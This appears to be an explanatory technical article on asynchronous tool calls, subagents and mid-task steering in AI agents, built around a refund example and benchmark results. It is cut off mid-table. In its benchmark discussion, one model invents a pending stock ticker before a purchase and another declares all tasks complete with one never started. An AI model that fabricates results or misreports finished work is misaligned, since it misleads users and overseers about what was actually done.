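# Asynchronous tool calls and mid-task steering in AI agents: ordering, repeated actions and control of work in progress

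## How an agent that keeps working differs from request and response

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, requesting an action, reading the result and requesting another until it has finished the task. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests, such as running commands, looking up orders or sending emails, and passes the results back. In the simplest agents, the model and the harness strictly take turns, and the person who set the task waits until they finish.

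Developers have been loosening that alternation, mostly to save time. Agents now start several actions at once, keep working before results come back, and accept new instructions while they run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the last two among the new features of that model family. Strict alternation automatically settled some questions, such as whether a payment has gone through before the agent picks its next step. Without it, developers have to settle them deliberately. These questions matter most to a person trying to correct or stop an agent, because a correction is much less useful after the payment has gone through.

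### The ordinary loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other harnesses follow much the same steps. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is a command shell and the argument is a command that prints a project's README file.

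A tool call has no effect until an application executes it. In the flow that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the developer's application runs the code, and the model sees only what the application sends back. Resham Joshi, who built a desktop harness called Crewroom, treats the model as untrusted for this reason, writing in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) that "its reply is a request, not a decision". The harness can run the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person agrees.

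If the harness does run the tool, it appends the result to the conversation. The call and its result share a call ID, which links them. The harness then sends the whole conversation to the model again, and the model resumes. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. As a result of this appending, the model reads events in the order in which the harness added them. In the ordinary loop, that is also the order in which they happened.

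The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. That message ends the turn and returns control to the user, whose next message starts a new turn. A single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. Bolin and Joshi both use "turn" in this sense, but Anthropic's *Agent loop* counts every pass through the loop as a turn. An agent that runs some tests, reads two files, edits one and reports success has taken one turn by Bolin's count and four by Anthropic's. Bolin and Joshi's sense is more useful for questions of control because it marks where the agent hands control back to the user.

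Some tool calls only read information, while others are writes, which change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, an inbox or a file. OpenAI's examples of what a developer might connect to a model include both weather lookups and refunds for lost orders. Inside the loop, both calls have a name, some arguments, an ID and a result. But running a weather lookup twice wastes only a second or so, while running a refund twice pays the customer twice.

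### What the alternation guarantees

With one tool call per reply, the loop provides three things that a developer never has to ask for.

Only one action runs at a time, so no tool can change a file while another is reading it. Some providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let developers enforce this with a setting that limits each reply to at most one tool call.

The model also receives a tool's result before it makes its next decision, and it generates nothing while the tool runs. The message format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* enforces this order, because results must follow the calls they answer with no other message in between, or the service returns an error. An agent using that format can't start writing an email about a refund until the conversation contains some result for the refund.

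In a request-and-response system, the user's instructions change only between turns. Every action within a turn follows the same request, so no one has to work out which version of the instructions an action followed.

Two of these are weaker than they look. Before its next decision, the model has only a report of the outcome, which can be wrong. When Joshi tested Crewroom in its one-shot mode, the harness reported that a command with a 3-second limit had timed out. This was misleading because the command kept running, finished making its changes, and held the turn open for 45 seconds. This is one failure in one harness, found by the person who built it, so it is little evidence of how often such failures happen. But the cause is not unique to Crewroom, since a timeout limits how long the harness waits, and the tool may not be notified when it expires.

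Fixed instructions, meanwhile, are a mixed blessing. A user who spots a mistake ten seconds into a long turn can either let the mistake play out or kill the whole run. Steering is the way around this: the user gives a running agent a new instruction that it should apply before its current work ends. OpenAI offers it for its GPT-6 models, with the caveat in OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* that a new message does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools already running. (Researchers who study the insides of models use "steering" for something else, the direct alteration of a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Steering a running agent involves only words added to its conversation.)

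### Parallel, asynchronous, background, delegated

People describe at least four arrangements as agents "doing several things at once". They differ in who waits for whom and in which parts of the alternation between request and response they break.

With parallel calls, the model puts several tool calls into one reply. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the developer run them together or in sequence, but the next message must contain a result for every call. If the harness skips a call, it returns an error result with a short explanation, for instance that an earlier file write failed. The model therefore still has the outcome of every call before it continues. However, actions may now overlap, and the model has to wait for the slowest one. If two lookups run together and one takes a second and the other twenty, the model waits twenty seconds.

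Whether the overlap is dangerous depends on the tools. Anthropic considers independent, read-only operations usually safe to run together, and suggests that tools with side effects might be better run one after another. Its kit for building agents does this by default, running read-only tools concurrently and tools that modify state in sequence. Even harmless reads can be tracked incorrectly. Joshi describes harnesses that keep open calls in a queue and close the oldest whenever any call finishes. If the second call finishes first, such a harness marks the first as done. Matching each result to its call by ID avoids this.

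With an asynchronous call, the model keeps working without waiting for the result. It might answer another part of the question or call another tool while the earlier call is in flight, which means started but not yet known to have finished or failed. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) credits the method to a 2024 proposal by Gim and colleagues and extends it to messages that the user sends while the model is working. OpenAI has since built asynchronous calls into its interface, from GPT-6 Astra onwards. Whether calls are asynchronous doesn't depend on how many there are, since a single call can be asynchronous and the model can still have to wait for ten parallel calls.

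An agent that keeps working while a tool runs can no longer count on knowing the outcome before its next decision, and the model gains no new way of perceiving events. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) points out that the software may run things concurrently, but a typical model still reads each completed result as a later event in one ordered history. Suppose a tool takes effect at 2 seconds and its result joins the conversation at 15. The result then appears after everything the model wrote in those thirteen seconds, some of which may have assumed that nothing had happened yet.

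Background generation is also called "asynchronous", but it differs from asynchronous tool calling. Instead of waiting for the model, the user's program starts a response, receives an ID, and checks back until the status changes from queued or in progress to something final. OpenAI offers this for problems that take a model several minutes. Google's *Background execution* gives the practical reason that standard web requests typically close after 60 seconds. The agent's loop does not have to change. A model running in the background can still call one tool at a time and wait for each result, so switching this mode on does not by itself create the problems of asynchronous calls. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* makes the same distinction.

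Subagents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a version in which a root agent can create subagents, send them messages, wait for them and interrupt them. By default, up to three are active at once. Each has its own context, so it does not automatically see what the others have read or done. Even if each subagent makes one call at a time and waits for the result before its next step, calls from different subagents can overlap, and one subagent can act without knowing the result of another's call. For example, one could refund an order while another, working on the same customer's complaint, issues credit for it. OpenAI advises using a single agent where several "would contend over the same mutable resource", and the amount still refundable on an order is such a resource.

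Real systems mix these arrangements. For example, a background run may contain subagents that each make parallel calls. But OpenAI warns developers against combining asynchronous tools with parallel calls in its multi-agent mode.

### A $40 refund

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A shop uses an agent to handle orders. The user works at the shop, and the customer is a third party who sees only what reaches their bank account and inbox. The agent checks the stock because the email to the customer is supposed to mention whether the item is available again.

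| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The user asks the agent to refund $40 of an order and email the customer. |
| 1 s | The agent starts a stock check that takes 20 seconds, and sends the refund to a payment service. The service accepts no idempotency key. |
| 6 s | The user writes: "give store credit instead". |
| 11 s | The refund call times out. Its outcome is unknown. |

An idempotency key is a label that a program sends with a write so that the service performs the write at most once, even if the request arrives several times. This service doesn't support idempotency keys, so it processes two requests for $40 as two separate refunds.

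"Unknown" covers three possibilities. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have paid the $40, but its confirmation was lost on the way back. Or the service may still be working on the request and could pay at 12 seconds, or at 30. The harness cannot distinguish these cases, because in each one ten seconds passed without an answer.

Not all of these problems arise because the agent keeps working while calls are pending. If the agent had worked in strict alternation and checked the stock first, the check would have ended at 21 seconds and the agent would then have sent the refund. It would have done so despite the correction the user wrote at 6 seconds, because a strictly alternating agent reads new instructions only when the turn is over. If it had sent the refund first, it would have met the same timeout at 11 seconds and known just as little. An agent that keeps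 working has a chance to act on the correction, but it also has more unfinished work when the correction arrives.

At 11 seconds, the agent cannot tell whether the refund went through, because the conversation holds a timeout under the refund's call ID. If the service's confirmation arrives at 14 seconds, that call will have two conflicting results. The stock figure due at 21 seconds may also be out of date, because the shop may have sold the item after the stock was checked.

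The agent also has to decide whether to send the refund again. If the first request failed and the user still wanted the money sent, not resending it would leave the customer without the $40. If the first request succeeded, a second would bring the total refunded to $80.

Whether the user's correction arrived in time depends on the commit point, the moment after which an action has taken effect and its tool can no longer withdraw it. The correction came five seconds after the agent sent the refund request and five seconds before the timeout, but neither interval determines whether the refund had committed. It may have committed before the user started typing, or it may never commit. If the agent simply follows the correction and issues store credit, the customer could end up with both the refund and the credit.

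Finally, suppose that at 11 seconds the user presses stop, or a supervisor whose approval the shop requires rejects the refund. What this can still prevent depends on the state of each action. The email has not gone out, the stock check has ten seconds left to run, and the refund request is with a payment service that the harness does not control.

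## Asynchronous tool calls and the record of pending work

A tool call is asynchronous only if the model continues working before the result exists, however slow the tool is. Some message formats require a response to every call before the conversation can continue, even if there is no result yet. For tools that may run for hours, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) has the harness send an interim response stating that the job is still running, and the real result later. The call is asynchronous because the model continues after the interim response, without the result. The guide also gives the option of splitting the job between a tool that submits it and a tool that checks its status. Both calls are synchronous because each returns at once, but the job keeps running between them. In either design, an agent can mistake a submitted job for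 a finished one.

In the ordinary loop, the conversation is an adequate record of unfinished work, because the only work pending is whatever the model last requested. If the model can continue before a call returns, a call from many messages ago may still be pending, so some part of the system has to keep a list of pending calls.

### OpenAI's protocol

With GPT-6 Astra and later models, a developer makes a tool asynchronous by setting `async: true` in its definition. The model's call carries a call ID as usual, but the model does not wait for the result. In an example from OpenAI, the user asks for the weather in Paris and for three essentials for any city trip. The model starts the weather lookup and can list the essentials in the same reply. When the lookup finishes, the harness sends the result in a later request, under the original call ID. If the user and the model have exchanged other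 messages by then, the request continues from the newest response but keeps the original call ID.

The agent can therefore end its reply and return control to the user while a job is still running. Unlike in the ordinary loop, a final message doesn't mean that the agent has no pending calls.

The harness, which is the developer's own application, has to start each job, detect when it ends, return the result and deal with jobs that never end. OpenAI does not run or track these jobs, and the tools it hosts can't be asynchronous. In OpenAI's sample program, the job is a thread inside the running process, which is fine for a demonstration. If a process like that crashed in the middle of a refund, the payment service might still send the money, and the developer would have no record linking the refund to the call.

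The model may need a result before it can continue. OpenAI suggests that developers write a wait tool, an ordinary synchronous tool that returns when the jobs named in the call have finished. The model names each job by giving its asynchronous call a task handle, such as `widget_price_1`, and the harness keeps a registry that links each handle to its call ID and running job. Because the model makes up the handle as it writes the call, it can start two price lookups and ask to wait for both in the same reply. The harness must therefore register each job before it processes a wait that depends on it. The model also can't reuse a handle, even after the job has finished, because a wait for a second lookup of the same price might match the first lookup and return immediately.

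The wait tool returns only a status, while the results go back on their original call IDs. OpenAI tells developers to put the results before the status, so that the model has them when it resumes. If the harness sent "completed" first and the prices in a later request, the model would resume with a message that both lookups were done but without the prices. It might then wait again, repeat the lookups or make up the prices.

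For the $40 refund, a registry at 11 seconds might look like this:

| Task handle | Call ID | Job | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stock_1` | `call_a` | Stock check | Running |
| `refund_1` | `call_b` | $40 refund | Timed out, outcome unknown |

OpenAI's example registry has only the first three columns, which are enough for price lookups. The refund needs the fourth column because a simple harness might close the entry at the timeout, before the outcome is known. The email has no row because the agent hasn't started it, so it exists only as an instruction in the conversation.

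Some frameworks keep the record for the developer. LiveKit's *Async tools* describes one for voice agents that can give the model a tool for listing running tasks. The list is useful for finding tasks to cancel, but it can omit pending work because it includes only calls that the developer has marked as cancellable. LiveKit warns that most orders and payments are not safe to interrupt partway through, so a developer who followed that advice would leave the refund off the list. The framework also drops pending updates from an agent's tools when that agent hands the conversation to another, unless the developer has bundled those tools to survive the handover.

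### Interrupts, placeholders and early starts

Researchers had been working on the model's side of this problem for about two years before OpenAI's release. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents*, built a voice agent around a ledger, a single list of everything the model can see. When the harness sends a tool request, it adds a notice with a request ID, and when the response arrives, it adds another with the same ID. The ledger therefore records that a request was sent, not just that the model asked for it. Each event also has a priority. By default, a tool's response can interrupt text that the model is still generating, but not speech that the user is already hearing. Ginart and colleagues shared sample recordings and judged the results qualitatively, so their work is evidence that the design can run, but not of how much time it saves.

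Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024), in *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling*, applied a similar idea at the level of individual tokens, the small chunks of text that a model generates. In their system, AsyncLM, the harness inserts each result into the model's output as an interrupt, labelled with the job it belongs to. The harness holds interrupts back while the model is writing a call, since a result inserted into a half-written argument could garble both. When the model has nothing left to do until a result arrives, it writes a special marker called a trap, which signals to the harness that the model is waiting and has not finished. The harness also prevents the model from writing interrupt markers itself, so the model can't fake the arrival of a result. Gim and colleagues trained small Llama models on simulated interrupts and gave GPT-4o examples of the format in its prompt.

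AsyncFC needs no such training. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a design for models that expect a result straight after every call. The harness starts the tool and immediately returns a placeholder for the result. The model can use that placeholder as an argument in its next call, which the harness holds until the first call has produced the real value. Finished results enter the conversation between the model's replies, each next to its placeholder. If the model needs an actual value before it can continue, it calls `await_future`.

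Because the model now issues calls faster than the tools can finish them, AsyncFC also has to control their order. By default, it runs them one at a time in the order the model wrote them. Developers can loosen this by declaring which data each tool reads and writes. Calls that conflict still run in the model's order, and the rest can run at the same time. AsyncFC treats a tool with no declaration as if it read and wrote everything, so a missing declaration slows the work but doesn't put the data at risk. An incorrect declaration could put the data at risk by letting conflicting calls run together.

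If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels only the calls that depend on it. Suppose the agent had queued a store credit behind the refund, with both tools declared as writing to the same order. If the refund tool reported its timeout as an error, AsyncFC would cancel the credit. That is the safe outcome, since the customer might already have the $40. But the model would then read that the refund had failed, although a timeout doesn't show whether the refund went through.

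Speculative calling starts even earlier, before the user has finished the request. (The term can also mean using a small, fast model to guess the main model's next call, as in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025).) In *Building Interactive Real-Time Agents with Asynchronous I/O and Speculative Tool Calling*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) feed the model a transcript a few words at a time while the user is still speaking. The harness runs read-only tools as soon as the model calls them, but holds writes. If the user's next words change the request, the model can remove a call or replace it by reusing its number. The harness releases the writes once the user has finished and the model has either moved on to a new call number or paused. Hooper and colleagues call this moment the "commit point", though a write may only start then and takes effect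 later.

Reads are not always safe. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) raises privacy as a separate problem with calls issued before the agent has decided it needs them. A web search changes nothing, but the search provider still sees the query, even if the user was about to withdraw it.

The reported speed-ups come from very different tests:

| System | Speed-up | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
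| AsyncLM | 1.6× to 5.4× | One call at a time | Tools taking 30 to 500 milliseconds; Llama 3.2 3B run locally, GPT-4o emulated; correct answers included in the prompt |
| AsyncFC, coding | 1.40× | A coding agent that runs its calls in sequence | 300 tasks; GPT-5.6 Sol; real tool times |
| AsyncFC, web search | 1.26× | Synchronous calling | About 30 pairs of tasks; GPT-4o; real tool times |
| Speculative calling, cloud model | 1.3× to 1.7× | An agent that waits for the full request and for each tool | OpenAI's Realtime interface; 500 requests from each of two benchmarks; simulated speech |
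| Speculative calling, small models | 1.6× to 2.2× | The same models trained to wait | Two 3-billion-parameter models; simulated speech |

AsyncLM's 5.4× is the least useful of these figures for predicting what a developer would gain. It comes from the emulated GPT-4o, on cases that each combined three unrelated tasks. In the same test, ordinary parallel calls were already 3.2 times as fast as single calls, so letting the model continue while tools ran added a further speedup of about 1.7 times. When Gim and colleagues built a version on OpenAI's public interface, it took 1.5 times as long as parallel calling. Each interrupt required a new request, and GPT-4o took 310 milliseconds on average to start replying, while the average tool took 110 milliseconds to run.

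The coding result for AsyncFC is better evidence because the test used a recent model and real tools. The agent solved 79.3% of the tasks with AsyncFC and 79.0% without it. In the same test, parallel calls alone gave a speed-up of only 1.04×. The web search result is weaker because Feng and colleagues had to combine tasks in pairs to create work that could overlap, and about 30 pairs are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

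Speculative calling did well on synthetic speech, lowering accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Hooper and colleagues then tried the small models on 177 requests from real speakers, who hesitated and changed their minds. Compared with versions that waited for the whole request, accuracy fell from 22.0% to 13.6% for one model and from 19.2% to 15.3% for the other. Both were also slower, partly because they repeated actions. This is a bad sign for a method meant for live conversation, although these models were very small and the cloud model might do better on this set.

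Feng and colleagues give a formula for the most that asynchrony could save:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{LLM}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{\max(T_{\text{LLM}}, T_{\text{cp}})}$$

$R$ is the maximum speed-up, $T_{\text{LLM}}$ is the time the model spends generating, $T_{\text{tool}}$ is the total time the tools take, and $T_{\text{cp}}$ is the time taken by the longest chain of tools that must run one after another. A synchronous agent takes the model's time plus the tools' time. An ideal asynchronous agent takes only as long as the model or the longest chain, whichever is slower. If tools take up very little of the total time, overlapping them with the model saves little. *ETA* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 handled customer service tasks, the model's own reasoning took almost all of the running time and tools took 4.1%. Even perfect overlap would have made the agent only 1.043 times as fast.

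### Polling for long jobs

OpenAI's protocol covers the exchange between the model and the harness. When a job takes an hour, a similar problem arises between the harness and the service that does the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. MCP's *Tasks* describes an extension for calls that take too long to answer over an open connection.

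A harness that supports the extension indicates this in each request. The server then determines whether to return the ordinary result or a task ID. If it returns a task ID, the harness polls the task's status at intervals the server suggests, until the status is completed, failed or cancelled. The final status response contains the result, so the harness doesn't need to fetch it separately. A task can also pause for input, which suits jobs that need a person's confirmation halfway through. The server isn't required to stop a task when it receives a cancellation request.

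The extension protects the record better than a thread in memory does. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server from returning a task ID until it has durably created the task. The harness should store the ID on disk so it can resume polling after a crash. An experimental version from November 2025 included a way to list tasks, but the July 2026 revision removed it, as Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* explains. Listing tasks safely depended on knowing which client was asking, and the protocol no longer has sessions to identify it. A harness that loses a task ID therefore has no standard way to ask the server which tasks are still running. The server may also discard a task once its stated lifetime has passed.

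In this extension, "completed" means that the request finished and returned a result, which may be an error from the tool. The task could be "completed" even if the payment service rejected the refund, so a harness that passed on only the status would mislead the model.

The model may still be waiting while the harness polls, so polling alone does not make a call asynchronous. To let the model continue, a developer could combine the two protocols by storing the MCP task ID in the registry, next to the ID of the call that the result must eventually answer.

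### How models lose track

A good registry doesn't help much if the model doesn't use it. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of several tasks when results arrive late. It combines 358 checked tasks, such as managing files or buying shares, into 712 cases with two or three independent tasks each. The model calls one function per round. The test system replies that the function is running and delivers the result in a later round, so an efficient model works on another task in between. A case counts as solved only if the model completes every task in it, with the right calls and the right final state.

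GPT-4.1 had the best score of the 19 models, at 38.06%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.44%, GPT-5 31.32%, and the smallest Llama model 1.26%. These scores understate how well the models did on individual tasks, because one failed task fails the whole case. GPT-4.1 completed about 67% of the individual tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved roughly 36% of the cases, close to its actual score. The overall score alone therefore doesn't show that handling several tasks at once was the problem.

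Llama 3.3 70B solved fewer cases when results were delayed than when they came back immediately. Its score fell from 25.0% to 10.0% on cases that paired two similar tasks, and from 16.7% to 8.3% on those that paired different ones. Longer delays usually lowered scores too. When results took two rounds to arrive, GPT-4.1's score dropped to 26.40%, although Qwen-Max's rose from 25.56% to 30.76%. Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, found a smaller average drop, from 29.7% to 26.0%, in agents that manage subagents.

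The models Shi and colleagues tested are all at least a generation older than GPT-6, and OpenAI's asynchronous mode doesn't support any of them, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The kinds of failure are more likely to persist in current models.

In one example, a model had to find the stock ticker of a company called Alpha Tech, check the price and buy shares. It requested the ticker and, before the answer came, looked up the price of "ATGL". The real ticker was ALPH. The model had treated a pending result as if it had arrived and guessed its value. Another model finished two of its three tasks and declared everything complete without starting the third. A third model attached a file-system command to the share-buying task. Many other failures, such as badly formatted calls and wrong arguments, can happen just as easily when no result is late.

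The guess about the ticker is the most dangerous of these errors, because the next step was a purchase. Several designs above guard against it. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model never to invent a result, and AsyncLM prevents the model from writing a fake interrupt. AsyncFC gives the model a label to pass along, so it has less reason to guess. Hooper and colleagues' harness repeats the list of active calls whenever the model makes a call or the user adds to the request. None of these measures would have helped the model that forgot its third task, because a list of calls does not include tasks that nobody has started. A harness would need to keep a separate list of the user's requests.

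### When waiting is the right choice

Gim and colleagues proved that asynchronous calling is never slower than parallel calling if the calls don't depend on each other and overheads are ignored. The proof is only about speed, so it doesn't establish that an agent should never wait when it has something else to do. Feng and colleagues come closer to that view when they describe AsyncFC as ideal for "write-only" actions, such as booking tickets and sending emails, because the model doesn't need the output to continue.

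The refund is a counterexample. Under the original request, asynchrony saves no time, because the email needs the stock figure, which arrives at 21 seconds. An agent that made both calls in parallel and waited could send the email just as soon. The asynchronous agent's advantage is that it can react before the stock figure arrives, first to the user's message at 6 seconds and then to the timeout at 11 seconds.

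In that time, the agent can safely draft the email, leaving a gap for the stock figure, and let the stock check keep running, since an unneeded check wastes very little. But it should wait for the refund result before issuing the store credit, because the credit is right only if the refund doesn't go through. A model that looks only at whether it has all the arguments would conclude that it can go ahead, since it already knows the customer, the order and the amount, and the credit call needs no output from the refund call.

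So when deciding whether to wait for pending work, the agent should consider whether any possible outcome of that work would make its next action wrong, and how hard that action would be to undo. It can draft the email at any time, but it should wait before sending it or issuing the credit.

The agent also has to wait for the outcome of the refund, not just for the call to end. A wait on `refund_1` would return a timeout at 11 seconds, which doesn't show whether the customer has the money. The agent could instead ask the payment service for the refunds on this order, if the service supports this. An empty list would not be enough, because the service might still be processing the request. The agent should hold the credit until the service reports that it has paid or rejected the refund. If no such report comes, the agent should tell the user that the outcome is unknown.

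## Order: results that arrive late, out of date or twice

Suppose the payment service can list the refunds on an order. After the refund call times out at 11 seconds, the agent requests that list at 12 seconds (query A) and, when no reply comes, again at 14 seconds (query B). The reply to B arrives first and lists a $40 refund. The reply to A arrives three seconds later and lists none. The user wants store credit, which is right only if the customer doesn't already have the $40.

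The newest reply suggests that the credit is safe. But at least two histories fit what the agent saw:

| Time | If the payment went through | If the bank rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Service has not processed the refund | Service records the $40 refund |
| 12 s | Agent sends A; service reads its records and finds no refund | Agent sends A, which waits in a queue |
| 13 s | Service pays the $40 | |
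| 14 s | Agent sends B | Agent sends B |
| 15 s | Service reads its records for B and finds one refund | Service reads its records for B and finds one refund |
| 16 s | Reply to B arrives | Reply to B arrives |
| 17 s | | Bank rejects the payment; service removes the refund |
| 18 s | | Service reads its records for A and finds no refund |
| 19 s | Reply to A arrives | Reply to A arrives |

The agent sends the same queries and gets the same replies at the same times in both histories. If the payment went through, the credit would compensate the customer a second time.

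Calls have four separate orders, which the ordinary loop keeps identical:

- the order in which the agent issued them;
- the order in which they took effect, meaning when a write committed or when a read looked at the data;
- the order in which their results returned to the harness;
- the order in which the harness showed those results to the model.

In both histories, the agent issued A before B and received B's reply before A's. The histories differ only in which read the payment service performed first, and only that order determines which reply describes the current state. The harness can observe the order of the calls and replies, but it cannot observe the order of the reads because they happen inside the payment service.

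The harness sets the order in which the model sees results. Joshi explains that a harness can store results either as the calls finish or in the order the model made the calls, and that call order keeps replays of a conversation identical. In call order, the reply to A would appear above the reply to B. If the payment went through, a model that treated the lower reply as current would be right only by luck.

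Results can also wait between reaching the harness and reaching the model. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which three notifications reached Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while the model was already working. Claude Code queued them and passed them on about seven seconds later, when the next tool call returned. The model had chosen that call without knowing about any of the notifications.

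### "Happened before"

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that doesn't rely on clocks. Event $a$ happened before event $b$, written $a \to b$, if any of these holds:

1. Both events belong to the same process, and $a$ comes first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

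$a \to b$ means that $a$ could have influenced $b$. If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, the events are concurrent, even if they are an hour apart by the clock.

The agent sent A before B, and each read happened between its query and its reply, but this doesn't establish which read happened first. If one server handled both queries, it did so in some order, but the replies don't record it. If two servers handled them without exchanging any messages, the reads were concurrent and there is no order to recover.

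If the agent had waited for the reply to A before sending B, the service would have read its records for B after reading them for A. The reply to B would then be the more recent, unless the service answered it from an old copy of its records. Strict alternation between calls and replies always produces this order of reads.

Requests can arrive out of order even when it is certain which was sent first. In Lamport's example, a central scheduler grants requests in the order it receives them. One process sends the scheduler a request and then messages a second process, which sends its own request after receiving the message. The second request may still arrive first. The same could happen if an agent asked to reserve the last item in stock for one customer and then messaged a subagent, which tried to reserve it for another.

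Lamport solved this by numbering the events. Each process keeps a counter, advances it between events and stamps the count on every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the stamp. If $a \to b$, then $a$ always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first, because concurrent events get numbers too.

### Five kinds of awkward result

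A result can cause trouble in at least five ways, each calling for a different response:

| Kind | What it is | What a correct agent changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Still true, but arrives after the agent has moved on | Work that relied on a guess or an older figure | Work that the result doesn't affect |
| Stale | Was true, but the facts have since changed | Nothing to match the old facts; it checks again if it needs them | The newer state |
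| Conflicting | Disagrees with another result, and neither is simply older | Its conclusion, after comparing what each result covers | Work that doesn't depend on the disagreement |
| Duplicate | Repeats a result that the agent has already handled | Nothing | All finished work and checks |
| Partial | Covers only some of what the agent asked for | Provisional work, such as a draft | Any step that needs the complete result |

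Late and stale results are easy to confuse because both arrive after the agent has moved on, so the agent has to work out whether each one describes the current state or an earlier one. Async-RBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, has an example of each. In one task, the agent files an invoice and checks the folder and the summary table before the invoice's authoritative details arrive. It should then correct the record. In another, the agent has already saved a new $42 agreement with a seller when an older offer arrives, and it should keep the agreement.

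A result can also arrive on time and later become out of date. Zeng and colleagues describe a repair in which one subagent reports that all tests pass, and another then cleans up the code. The report no longer applies to the changed code, but the agent receives no message about this. It should rerun the affected tests and keep the parts of the repair that the cleanup didn't touch.

Conflicting results may both be correct. In another task, scans of a code repository's files and reachable history found no trace of a leaked secret, but a scan of its underlying object database found the secret in an object that the visible history no longer referred to. Choosing the most recent report, or the majority, could have left the secret in place. The refund's timeout and a later confirmation only appear to conflict, because a timeout is not evidence that the payment failed.

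Duplicate results can be hard to recognise. Two confirmations of a $40 refund could be one confirmation delivered twice or evidence of two payments. A refund number from the payment service would show which had happened, but the amount and the call ID may not. The next section covers how to prevent a second payment.

Partial results can mislead an agent about how broad a change should be. In a repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, an agent first added a special case for exponentials. A fuller report led it to change how the library handled functions in general, and a later report included a warning against extending that change to user-defined functions. The special case was a reasonable provisional step but would have been wrong as the final fix.

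### Matching, versions, dependencies and rechecking

A call ID keeps the harness from matching the reply to A with call B, but it doesn't show which reply is newer. Matching by ID can also fail. Joshi describes retried model replies that reuse IDs from an abandoned attempt, so that one ID gets two results, and weak models that produce blank or duplicate IDs. Joshi's rule is that every call gets exactly one result, so the timeout at 11 seconds counts as the refund's only result. A harness would have to deliver a confirmation at 14 seconds some other way, such as in a new message that mentions the call.

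If the payment service put version numbers on its replies, the harness could tell whether the reply to A or the reply to B reflects the later state of the order. Suppose the service raises an order's version by one at each change. If the payment went through, the reply to B would have the higher version. If the bank rejected it, the reply to A would. This works because the service knows the sequence of its own changes. The harness can't supply the numbers itself, because it would only be numbering the replies as they arrive. It also can't compare a version from the payment service with one from the stock system.

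The harness may be able to detect file changes itself. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) presents Concord, which links each tool result in the conversation to its source. When the source changes, Concord updates, annotates or suppresses the old content before the model reuses it. Changes in an outside payment service are harder to detect, because the harness has to query the service or rely on it to send notifications.

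AsyncFC uses declared dependencies to keep conflicting calls in the model's order. Declared dependencies can also show which finished work a new result affects. If the harness records that the email draft used the stock figure and that the credit depends on the refund, only the draft needs revising when the stock figure is corrected. The model has to follow the dependencies too. Shi and colleagues found that frequent switching between tasks was not enough for good performance, because models also had to remember which pending result each step needed.

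The agent can also check the current state just before it acts, but models often fail to do this. *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests tool use in environments that change partway through, identifies acting on an outdated state as a dominant type of failure. In one example, a model kept retrying a route after it had become blocked. Models also misread why a tool had failed, or treated a successful tool call as proof that the task was done. A recheck would catch many of these errors, but the state can still change between the check and the action. Closing that gap requires a version check inside the write, which a later section on isolation covers.

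### How well agents handle awkward results

Async-RBench is the most direct test of these skills. Zeng and colleagues adapted its 200 tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, a main agent gives parts of the work to subagents and keeps working while they run. The tasks are split evenly across eight scenarios. Five match the kinds of result above, and the other three involve a subagent that fails, a change in the scope of the work, and a crucial result delayed while resources are short.

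Results would otherwise arrive at different times in each run, so a controller determines when the main agent sees each one. It holds a finished result until certain conditions are met, such as the agent having seen an earlier report or written a particular file. It adds at most one new result to each request to the model. The agent then responds at least once, and by default up to four times, before the next result appears. If the conditions aren't met within a set time, the controller releases the result anyway.

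Each task has one target result and a contract for handling it, which the agent cannot see. The contract states what the agent must change, what valid work it must preserve, what it must not do, what it must check again and what the final state must be. Some tasks don't need every part. The score gives equal weight to the response and its outcome:

$$\text{response score} = 100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

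$P$ is the average score, from 0 to 1, for making the required changes, preserving what should stay, obeying prohibitions and checking the work, counting only those that apply. $Q$ is the score for the final state. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept its original goals, but never checked the revision. The task prohibited nothing, so $P$ was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so $Q$ was 1 and the response scored 83.3. The skipped check lowered $P$ but would not have affected a score based only on the final proposal.

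Nine agents attempted every task three times. Each used one model for both the main agent and its subagents. Their overall response scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The averages varied widely between scenarios:

| Scenario | Mean of nine agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate report | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Subagent failure | 12.2 | 35.8 |
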